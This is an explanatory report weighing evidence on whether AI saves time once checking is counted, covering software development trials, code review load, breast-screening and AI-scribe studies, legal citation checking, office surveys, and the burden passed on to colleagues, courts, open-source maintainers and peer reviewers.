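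The 9% is only a rough measure of time spent checking. It includes some time spent cleaning up the code but leaves out time spent testing code, which the researchers labelled separately.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and doing the work by hand. Just over half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. The slowdown also seemed worse on tasks the developers knew well, as one would expect if there was less time to save on them.

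The developers didn't have to use AI, and they most likely kept using it because they thought it was saving them time. Some also found the work less tiring, which is a benefit even if the work takes longer.

The trial was small and is now mainly of historical interest. The tasks on which developers were allowed to use AI happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty (the unadjusted slowdown was 34%). They expected better results from more reliable tools and on smaller or less familiar projects.

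In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The results, published in February 2026, cover more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
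| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR still thinks AI probably saved time, and more than these estimates suggest, because developers held back the tasks they expected it to help with most. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to join, partly because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

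One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight smaller ones that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 with AI, a saving of 66%. If she submitted only the eight smaller tasks to the experiment, the measured saving would be 5%.

The tasks that developers did submit provide some support for this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The direction of this difference fits METR's explanation, but the submitted tasks can't show how much time AI would have saved on the tasks developers didn't submit.

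Time per task is also becoming harder to define. Some developers told METR that they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. If an agent takes 40 minutes and the developer spends five of them giving instructions and reading the result, the task took her five minutes or 40, depending on whether she did other work in between.

### The savings that developers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, equivalent to a 67% cut in time. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

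AI can make a task much faster without saving people that much time, because it also changes which tasks they do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour when it would have taken three days by hand. If she would never have built it by hand, she has spent an hour rather than saved three days, and the display may or may not be worth that hour.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their answers more realistic or led them to overcorrect. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

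The survey's threefold speedup is far larger than the savings METR measured in its experiments, but the survey and the experiments involved different people, tasks and tools. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compares perceived and measured savings for the same developers. The two differed by about 40 percentage points in that trial, and the gap may be larger or smaller with today's tools.

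### More code for each reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests and the AI use of 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

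Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines of changed code to 61, which suggests that engineers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller ones. They worked only about one more day a month. The extra lines might be wordier code, so the doubling is evidence of more activity but not necessarily of twice as much useful work.

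AI probably caused a large part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They estimate that AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, so AI or something else could have caused it. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and some other ways of estimating the effect gave smaller and less certain results.

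Code review changed even more than output per developer:

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Suppose ten reviewers originally faced 100 pull requests. By April 2026, 15 reviewers would face 310. Pull requests that no human reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99. Those with written human comments would have risen from 39 to 65, only a slight increase per reviewer (from 3.9 to 4.3).

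The company's records show much the same. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviews and silent approvals absorbed most of the extra pull requests.

After the target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, which includes hours when a pull request sat in a queue. He and colleagues did not measure how many minutes people spent reading, so the company's net time saved is unknown.

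Pull requests overall started to move faster again in early 2026, mainly because fewer of them had a thorough human review. Among those with written human comments, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merging. That threshold rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

### What a steady revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as human review declined. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden jump in obvious, serious faults.

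It is also possible that many of the lost human reviews caught few faults, or that automated reviewers caught the same ones. If so, the company was probably right to spend less of its reviewers' time on such reviews.

But the number of reverts can grow even when the rate is steady. If 2% of 1,000 pull requests are reverts, there are 20. At 3.1 times the volume and the same rate, there are 62. Each one may have disrupted somebody's work, even though the code is no more likely to fail than before.

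Developers also revert a change only if they notice a fault, and even then they often write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss faults that took longer to appear or that someone else fixed.

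Some problems may never lead to a revert. Code can work today and still be hard to change next year, particularly if only its author, or perhaps no one, has read it. An increase in such code would take time to become visible, and He and colleagues followed the company for only ten months after it set the target.

### How reviewers are coping

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and survey responses from 2,590. The median respondent reported spending six to ten hours a week on code review. Among those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

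Their answers about particular problems were more mixed:

| Problem | More common since AI | Less common since AI |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The pull request lacked evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

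AI seems to have made it easier to describe a change, but also to submit one without understanding it. If a developer can't explain her code, the reviewer has to work out what it was for, and 56% of developers said they now spend more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem.

In the survey, 71% of reviewers said they now concentrated more on design and purpose. Some of those interviewed welcomed this because AI had already removed small faults. But reviewers also have less time to read every line, so it is hard to say how much of the change is an improvement and how much is coping with the lack of time.

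Most developers who used AI to help with reviews said it made them better (78%) and faster (68%). But those who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI, which would explain the association even if AI made nothing worse. Still, the association is not evidence that AI review has solved the problem of volume.

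Developers found time and support from their company for code review most helpful, along with more checking by authors before they submitted their work. An author who checks her own AI-written code first may not reduce total checking time, but she knows what the change was meant to do and can often find a mistake faster than a colleague.

The trend in review may be different elsewhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of open-source projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the figure for human-written ones. However, 40% of the agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had used the agent. Independent review looks more common than it is for human-written code if that counts as review, but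 less common if it counts as an author checking her own work.

Other data suggest that reviewers have more work or that review is less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, in which review time rose by 441%. The data come from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams and so has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem. Review time in such data can also include waiting as well as reading, so reviewers' work may have risen by less.

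### From code to finished software

If reviewing and other human work hold up the extra code, finished software should increase less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks on their own:

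| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the 180% includes work by autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT Sloan, that these agents cannot release software themselves, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. Without the agents' work, commits rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

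Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code was useless without proportionally more human effort.) If code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

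output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited code could not raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are just for illustration. The researchers' model has several such stages, but it also implies that once code is plentiful, more of it adds very little unless people can do more of the later work or AI can take it over.

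The later work includes code review, testing, deciding what to build and preparing a release, so the shortfall in releases does not measure how long checking takes. Part of the shortfall may not come from human bottlenecks at all. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and a team with a fixed monthly schedule could add more features to each release without releasing more often. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools. Demirer and colleagues matched them on earlier activity and ran the same analysis on non-AI tools, but this cannot rule out every other reason for a burst of work.

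Data from four large app marketplaces avoid some of these problems because they show whether people use the resulting software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether these apps are worse or whether people haven't found them yet.

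## Does AI save time in medicine, law and office work once checking is counted?

Most of the good measurements outside software come from medicine, because hospital computer systems log when a doctor opens and closes a scan or a patient's record. Hospitals can therefore time some of their work almost as closely as software teams do. Evidence about law and office work is thinner, and much of it consists of arguments and surveys.

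AI has clearly reduced the number of scans radiologists have to read in breast screening, and it has saved many doctors some minutes a day on their notes. But it saves little or no time when an expert still has to study the whole case and check the AI's output too.

### Fewer second readings

In most organized European screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer. The second reading is mainly a check on the first. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reading.

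The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support. About 90% of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At exactly 90%, every 100 women would need 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%, which is close to the trial's actual cut of 44.3%.

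The radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures from the trial's final analysis, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in January:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
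|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening failed to detect and that are found between rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are important to track in a program that drops most second readings, because a rise would suggest that single readers were missing dangerous tumors. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It narrowly did so, as the rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The difference amounts to about 11 women, which is too few to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

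Cutting readings by 44% reduces radiologists' total work by much less. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, used records from Norway's screening program, where a reading takes 41 seconds on average. They rounded this up to a minute and estimated that reading screening mammograms takes 9% of radiologists' time at the country's breast centers. Replacing one of the two readers with AI for every woman would save 4.5% of their time.

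Extra recalls could easily use up that saving. When a scan looks suspicious, the center calls the woman back for more tests, which take a radiologist about an hour. Dropping one reading saves a minute per woman, so one additional recall for every 60 women would cancel the saving. Norway recalls 3.2% of women, and on these figures a rise to about 4.9% would erase the time saved.

MASAI stayed well short of that point. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. At Norwegian speeds, the two extra recalls per 1,000 women would take two hours, while the 886 fewer readings would save almost 15 hours. The true saving may be smaller, because the remaining readings could take longer. In Denmark's national program, recalls fell by about a fifth with AI, though that comparison was not randomized.

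### A second opinion to weigh

Radiologists save much less time when AI gives them advice without reducing the number of readings. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which readers took about as long per case with AI support (149 seconds) as without it (146 seconds). The advice was still useful, since their sensitivity rose from 83% to 86%.

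*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information the AI lacked, such as the patient's history. Radiologists took longer when they had the AI's predictions, and their performance did not improve on average. The contextual information did improve their performance.

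The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own impressions. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow on a chest X-ray, and the AI predicts pneumonia because of the same shadow, their agreement adds little evidence. A radiologist who counts the prediction as separate evidence will become too confident. Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

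Specialists may also look at an AI's result without using it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI results often differed from the radiologists' judgments and came without explanations. Radiologists in only one department consistently used the results in their final judgments, by working to relate the AI's findings to their own. In the other two, any time radiologists spent on the AI's results had little effect on their diagnoses.

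### Notes that write themselves

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor reviews and edits. Doctors are in a good position to check these drafts because they heard the conversation, usually not long before.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to their usual way of writing notes. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, but it also fell by 18 seconds in the control group. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than 8 minutes over a day with 20 patients. DAX made no significant difference.

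This average includes many notes that doctors wrote without the scribe, since they used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, doctors saved closer to 80 seconds per visit when they used it.

Clinicians at the University of Wisconsin used their scribe much more, for a median of 71% of notes, and saved more time. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, gave 66 clinicians access on randomly assigned dates. Time spent in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. A summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials also reports 30 minutes less work outside working hours, but that result depended partly on extreme values, some of which were artifacts of how the researchers converted the data to eight-hour days. When they excluded the top 3% of observations, the saving fell to about 11 minutes and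 was no longer statistically significant.

AI scribes may save less time overall than they save on notes. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in April 2026, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five American institutions with 6,772 who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as checking documentation for accuracy or answering messages. The 2.6-minute gap could also be due to chance. Most adopters had chosen to use a scribe, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the randomized trials, but it covers far more people.

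In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient with the scribe and 5.3 without. Total time per patient was 13.2 minutes and 13.7 minutes respectively. That difference could easily be due to chance, although such a small study could also miss a real saving of half a minute. With the scribe, clinicians spent 77% of the consultation looking at the patient, compared with 70% without it, which patients may value more than a shorter visit.

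*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a sharper contrast in simulated visits. With AI scribes, documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, but the visits were not significantly shorter. Clinicians had to spend extra time reviewing and editing the drafts, so the fall in documentation overstates the time they saved.

These timings don't show whether the doctors checked the drafts enough. Doctors in the UCLA trial said the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. An omission is easy to miss in a fluent note, and missing one takes less time than fixing it, so part of the measured saving could come from errors that stayed in the record. The notes may also get longer, which would give later readers more to read. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced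 documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reports longer notes in another study.

### A lawyer's duty to check

A lawyer who asks AI to find supporting cases may never have read any of them, so she can't check them from memory the way a doctor can check a note about a conversation she remembers. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that this kind of checking will often cancel the time AI saves. It defines the net value of AI as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification, which is similar to net time saved but also counts money.

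Yuvaraj argues that AI models reproduce patterns in text with no built-in connection to the facts, and that their users can't see how they reached an answer. Because lawyers have strict duties of honesty, including a duty not to mislead the court, they must verify whatever a model produces. He concludes that any gain in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater need to verify, so the net value is often negligible. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he calls this a hypothesis.

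The premises support a duty to check AI output, but they don't establish how long checking takes. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* tries to estimate this with an invented example. A lawyer asks AI to do research that would take her ten hours by hand, and it returns 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more, which is at least 19 minutes per case.

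The comparison is less damaging to AI than it looks, because a careful lawyer would also have read the cases she found by hand. If reading 25 cases takes eight of the ten hours either way, AI can save at most the two hours she would have spent finding them. But if five of the 25 are invented or irrelevant, she wastes more than an hour and a half on them and still has to find replacements, so she saves almost nothing. Yuvaraj's conclusion could well be right for legal research if the tool makes that many errors, and wrong if it makes few.

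In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a lawyer objects that Yuvaraj has no timings, that lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. A reader answered in the comments that textbooks and case indexes don't contain invented cases, and that proving a case does not exist can take a long time. The reader also pointed out that a lawyer has to worry about what the AI left out. Checking every citation in a brief won't reveal an important case that is missing.

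Software could speed up some of this checking, but it is worst at catching the errors that lawyers most need help with. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested systems that look for citation errors in legal briefs. The best had an F1 score of 68.8%, a measure that combines the share of errors a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It performed worst on misrepresentations of real cases, which a lawyer can usually detect only by reading the case. Lawyers also cannot count on better models to solve the problem, since the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT.

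Studies that measured legal work are more favorable to AI than Yuvaraj's hypothesis. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial in which law students did six legal tasks with a reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview), with a specialized legal tool (Vincent AI) or without AI. Both AI tools significantly raised productivity on five of the tasks, by 34% to 140%. Students who used the reasoning model handed in some invented material, so part of their gain may have come from checking less than a lawyer should. The gain from the legal tool is more convincing because students who used it handed in about as much invented material as students without AI. Still, no client or judge depended on the students' work, and a practicing lawyer might check for longer.

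Lawyers can also limit AI to tasks that are easy to check. *From Process to Evidence* lists this as one option when verification takes a lot of effort. The lawyer can divide the work and use AI only on parts where she knows how reliable it is and can verify the result. For example, she might have it draft a chronology from 20 emails she has already read, but search for cases herself. She gives up some of the possible time savings but avoids most of the checking that worries Yuvaraj.

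### Customer support and the office

Customer-support agents can often judge a suggested reply quickly, because they have just read the customer's question and many questions recur. Frey, writing in Social Europe, cites a large field study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which an AI assistant raised support workers' productivity by about 14% on average. The study measured productivity mainly as problems resolved per hour, which already accounts for the time agents spent reading suggestions and rejecting bad ones.

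Frey attributes the gain partly to standardized tasks, which make outputs easier to evaluate. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why novices gained much more than experienced agents, since novices were presumably worse at judging the suggestions. Novices had more to learn from the suggestions, and Frey also credits the tool with spreading good practices quickly. Easy checking probably allowed the gain, while the difference between novices and experienced agents depended more on what each group already knew.

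For most other office work, the available figures come from surveys by software companies, several of which Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes. Workday estimates that correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor outputs uses up 37% of the time AI saves. If so, someone who gains ten hours loses almost four of them to rework and keeps a little over six. The document-software company Foxit found almost no net gain:

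| Foxit respondents | Time saved per week | Time spent checking per week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 4 h 36 min | 4 h 20 min | 16 min saved |
| Other users | 3 h 36 min | 3 h 50 min | 14 min lost |

Subtracting checking time from the time people say they save may count the checking twice. Suppose a report takes an employee five hours by hand, or one hour with AI followed by an hour of checking. If she says in a survey that AI saves her three hours, she has already allowed for the checking, and subtracting it again would give two. If she says four, she hasn't allowed for it, and the subtraction is correct. Foxit's results could mean that AI saves people almost nothing or that it saves them about four hours a week, depending on how respondents understood the question.

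Sage, which sells accounting software, found that 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification. But finance professionals spent much of their time verifying figures long before they had AI, and without a comparison from that time, we can't tell how much of this work AI has added.

All of these figures are also people's own estimates, and the software developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The companies have an interest in the results, too. Sage sells finance software and can profit from its report's advice that firms put the ability to review AI's work ahead of autonomy. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many office workers notice the burden of checking, but they are poor evidence of its size and can't establish whether AI saves office workers time overall.

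In the Sage survey, 71% of the finance leaders who responded would veto a tool that was 99% accurate if it could not produce readable reasons for every decision. This looks like algorithm aversion, but someone responsible for a company's accounts may be able to find the wrong 1% only by redoing the work. The veto could be sensible if those errors are expensive and the reasons make them easier to find, but it could be a costly mistake if people make more errors than the tool does.

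### Checking the system or checking each output

Frey expects AI to speed up work mainly where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test. Customer support and legal research fit this rule well, but breast screening does not. A missed cancer can do serious harm, and a radiologist can't tell on the day whether a clear result is correct. AI still reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do, because the researchers tested the whole procedure on more than 100,000 women and followed them to see which cancers it had missed. With that evidence, a clinic can let the AI send a scan to a single radiologist without having a second radiologist read every scan to check that decision.

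That approach suits tasks that people repeat many times in nearly the same form and whose right answers eventually become known. It would be much harder to apply to legal briefs, because they differ from one another and a lawyer is answerable for each one. She has to check every brief, and the time this takes depends largely on how much of the material she already knows.

An analyst who has just compiled sales figures and asks AI to write the report can check the draft in a few minutes because she knows what it should contain. If she asks AI to find the figures as well, she will get the report sooner, but she has to trace every number to its source before she can rely on it.

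## Who does the checking when AI output is passed on?

The analyst could also skip the tracing and send the AI-written report to her colleagues as it is. Suppose this saves her 40 minutes. The report is long and two of its figures disagree, so each of her five readers spends 15 minutes more on it than they would have spent on a report she wrote herself. The readers lose 75 minutes between them, and the organization loses 35:

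net time saved = time the sender saves − number of readers × extra time per reader

Nobody records this total. The analyst knows that she saved 40 minutes and will say so if asked, but each reader loses only 15 minutes and may blame a dull report. With one or two readers, the organization would still have saved time overall.

If she had spent 20 of her 40 minutes checking and spared her readers the extra work, the organization would have gained 20 minutes. But she has little reason to check, because it would take 20 minutes of her own time to save other people 75.

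*AI Debt*, a preprint from May 2026, describes unchecked AI work as a debt, by analogy with technical debt in software. The debt has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but someone other than the debtor often bears the burden. In the example, the principal would be the 20 minutes of checking that the analyst skipped, and the interest would be the time lost whenever another colleague opens the report. *AI Debt* therefore argues that organizations should measure time across a whole workflow. At the company where pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, that would include the time spent on review.

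### Colleagues

In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received some in the previous month. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admit to sending it at least sometimes.

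Recipients said they spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance, which BetterUp describes as "about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves". This could mean that the sender would have needed about 91 minutes to do the work properly, in which case the organization loses about 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent on the bad version. It could also mean that the recipient would have spent about 91 minutes on the work even if the sender had done it themselves. In that case, the recipient loses only about 20 minutes, and the organization saves time overall if AI saved the sender more than that.

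BetterUp converts all of this time into $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. That is a poor estimate of the company's loss on either reading, because it either leaves out what the sender saved or counts time the recipient would have spent anyway.

The survey also depends on people's memories and on their guesses about which work came from AI. People received padded reports from colleagues long before 2022, and the survey can't show how much AI has added to the problem. It is good evidence that many workers feel they are fixing problems caused by someone else's use of AI, but weak evidence of how much time this takes.

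### Courts

When a lawyer files a brief that cites invented cases, the opposing lawyer and the judge have to search for each case before concluding that it doesn't exist. One Texas judge complained that her court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A New York judge had to research the law on lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been settling a routine point of procedure.

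Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government put the total at 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

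New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth through late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. But some of it may disappear as he finds more decisions. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 earlier cases, so he must have found about 230 of those after the December count.

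If the decline is real, AI-assisted filings have probably become more reliable, because lawyers and litigants seem to be using AI more. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

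Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered. His count leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a court didn't discuss, so it can't measure how much time courts lose.

### Software maintainers

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations and a small team of maintainers. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to them, and the project used to pay for reports that proved correct. In 2025 people began to send large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist.

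Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried several ways to discourage AI-generated bug reports. According to LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough, and curl stopped paying for bug reports in early 2026.

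Later reports were much better. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, even though every report in the past few months involved AI. In April, 15 to 16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI-written reports began arriving in large numbers.

The better reports made more work for the maintainers, partly because there were so many of them. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Real flaws also take longer to deal with than invented ones, because someone has to write a patch, find when the mistake entered the code, and publish an advisory. If a bad report takes an hour to reject and a real flaw takes eight hours to handle, ten reports take 17 hours when one is real and 45 hours when five are.

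Since 26 October, curl has asked people to submit minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help to assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this spreads the work without reducing it. On 5 November, the maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that the project had joined voluntarily. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

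| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the last report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real fault, so the main problem was exaggeration. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Many faults that AI finds arise only from combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Eleven of the 41 were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote, and he suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

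### Peer reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences also rely on other people to check what authors send them. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to be a rough filter, and that AI has lowered this effort without making papers comparably easier to check. Since each new reader has to repeat the checking, a field can keep up only while

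checking time per paper × number of papers ≤ time that reviewers have

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and gives each one three four-hour reviews, which takes 120,000 hours in total. If submissions rise by half and reviewers can't spare more time, the average review has to shrink to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Some reviewers already use AI to cope with the work or to avoid it. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. A careless AI review passes some of the checking back to the paper's authors, who have to work out whether its criticisms make sense.

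In October 2025, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began requiring survey articles in computer science to pass peer review first. AI had made such surveys fast and easy to write. The rule protects arXiv's moderators and readers, but it moves much of the checking to journals' reviewers rather than to the people who wrote the surveys.

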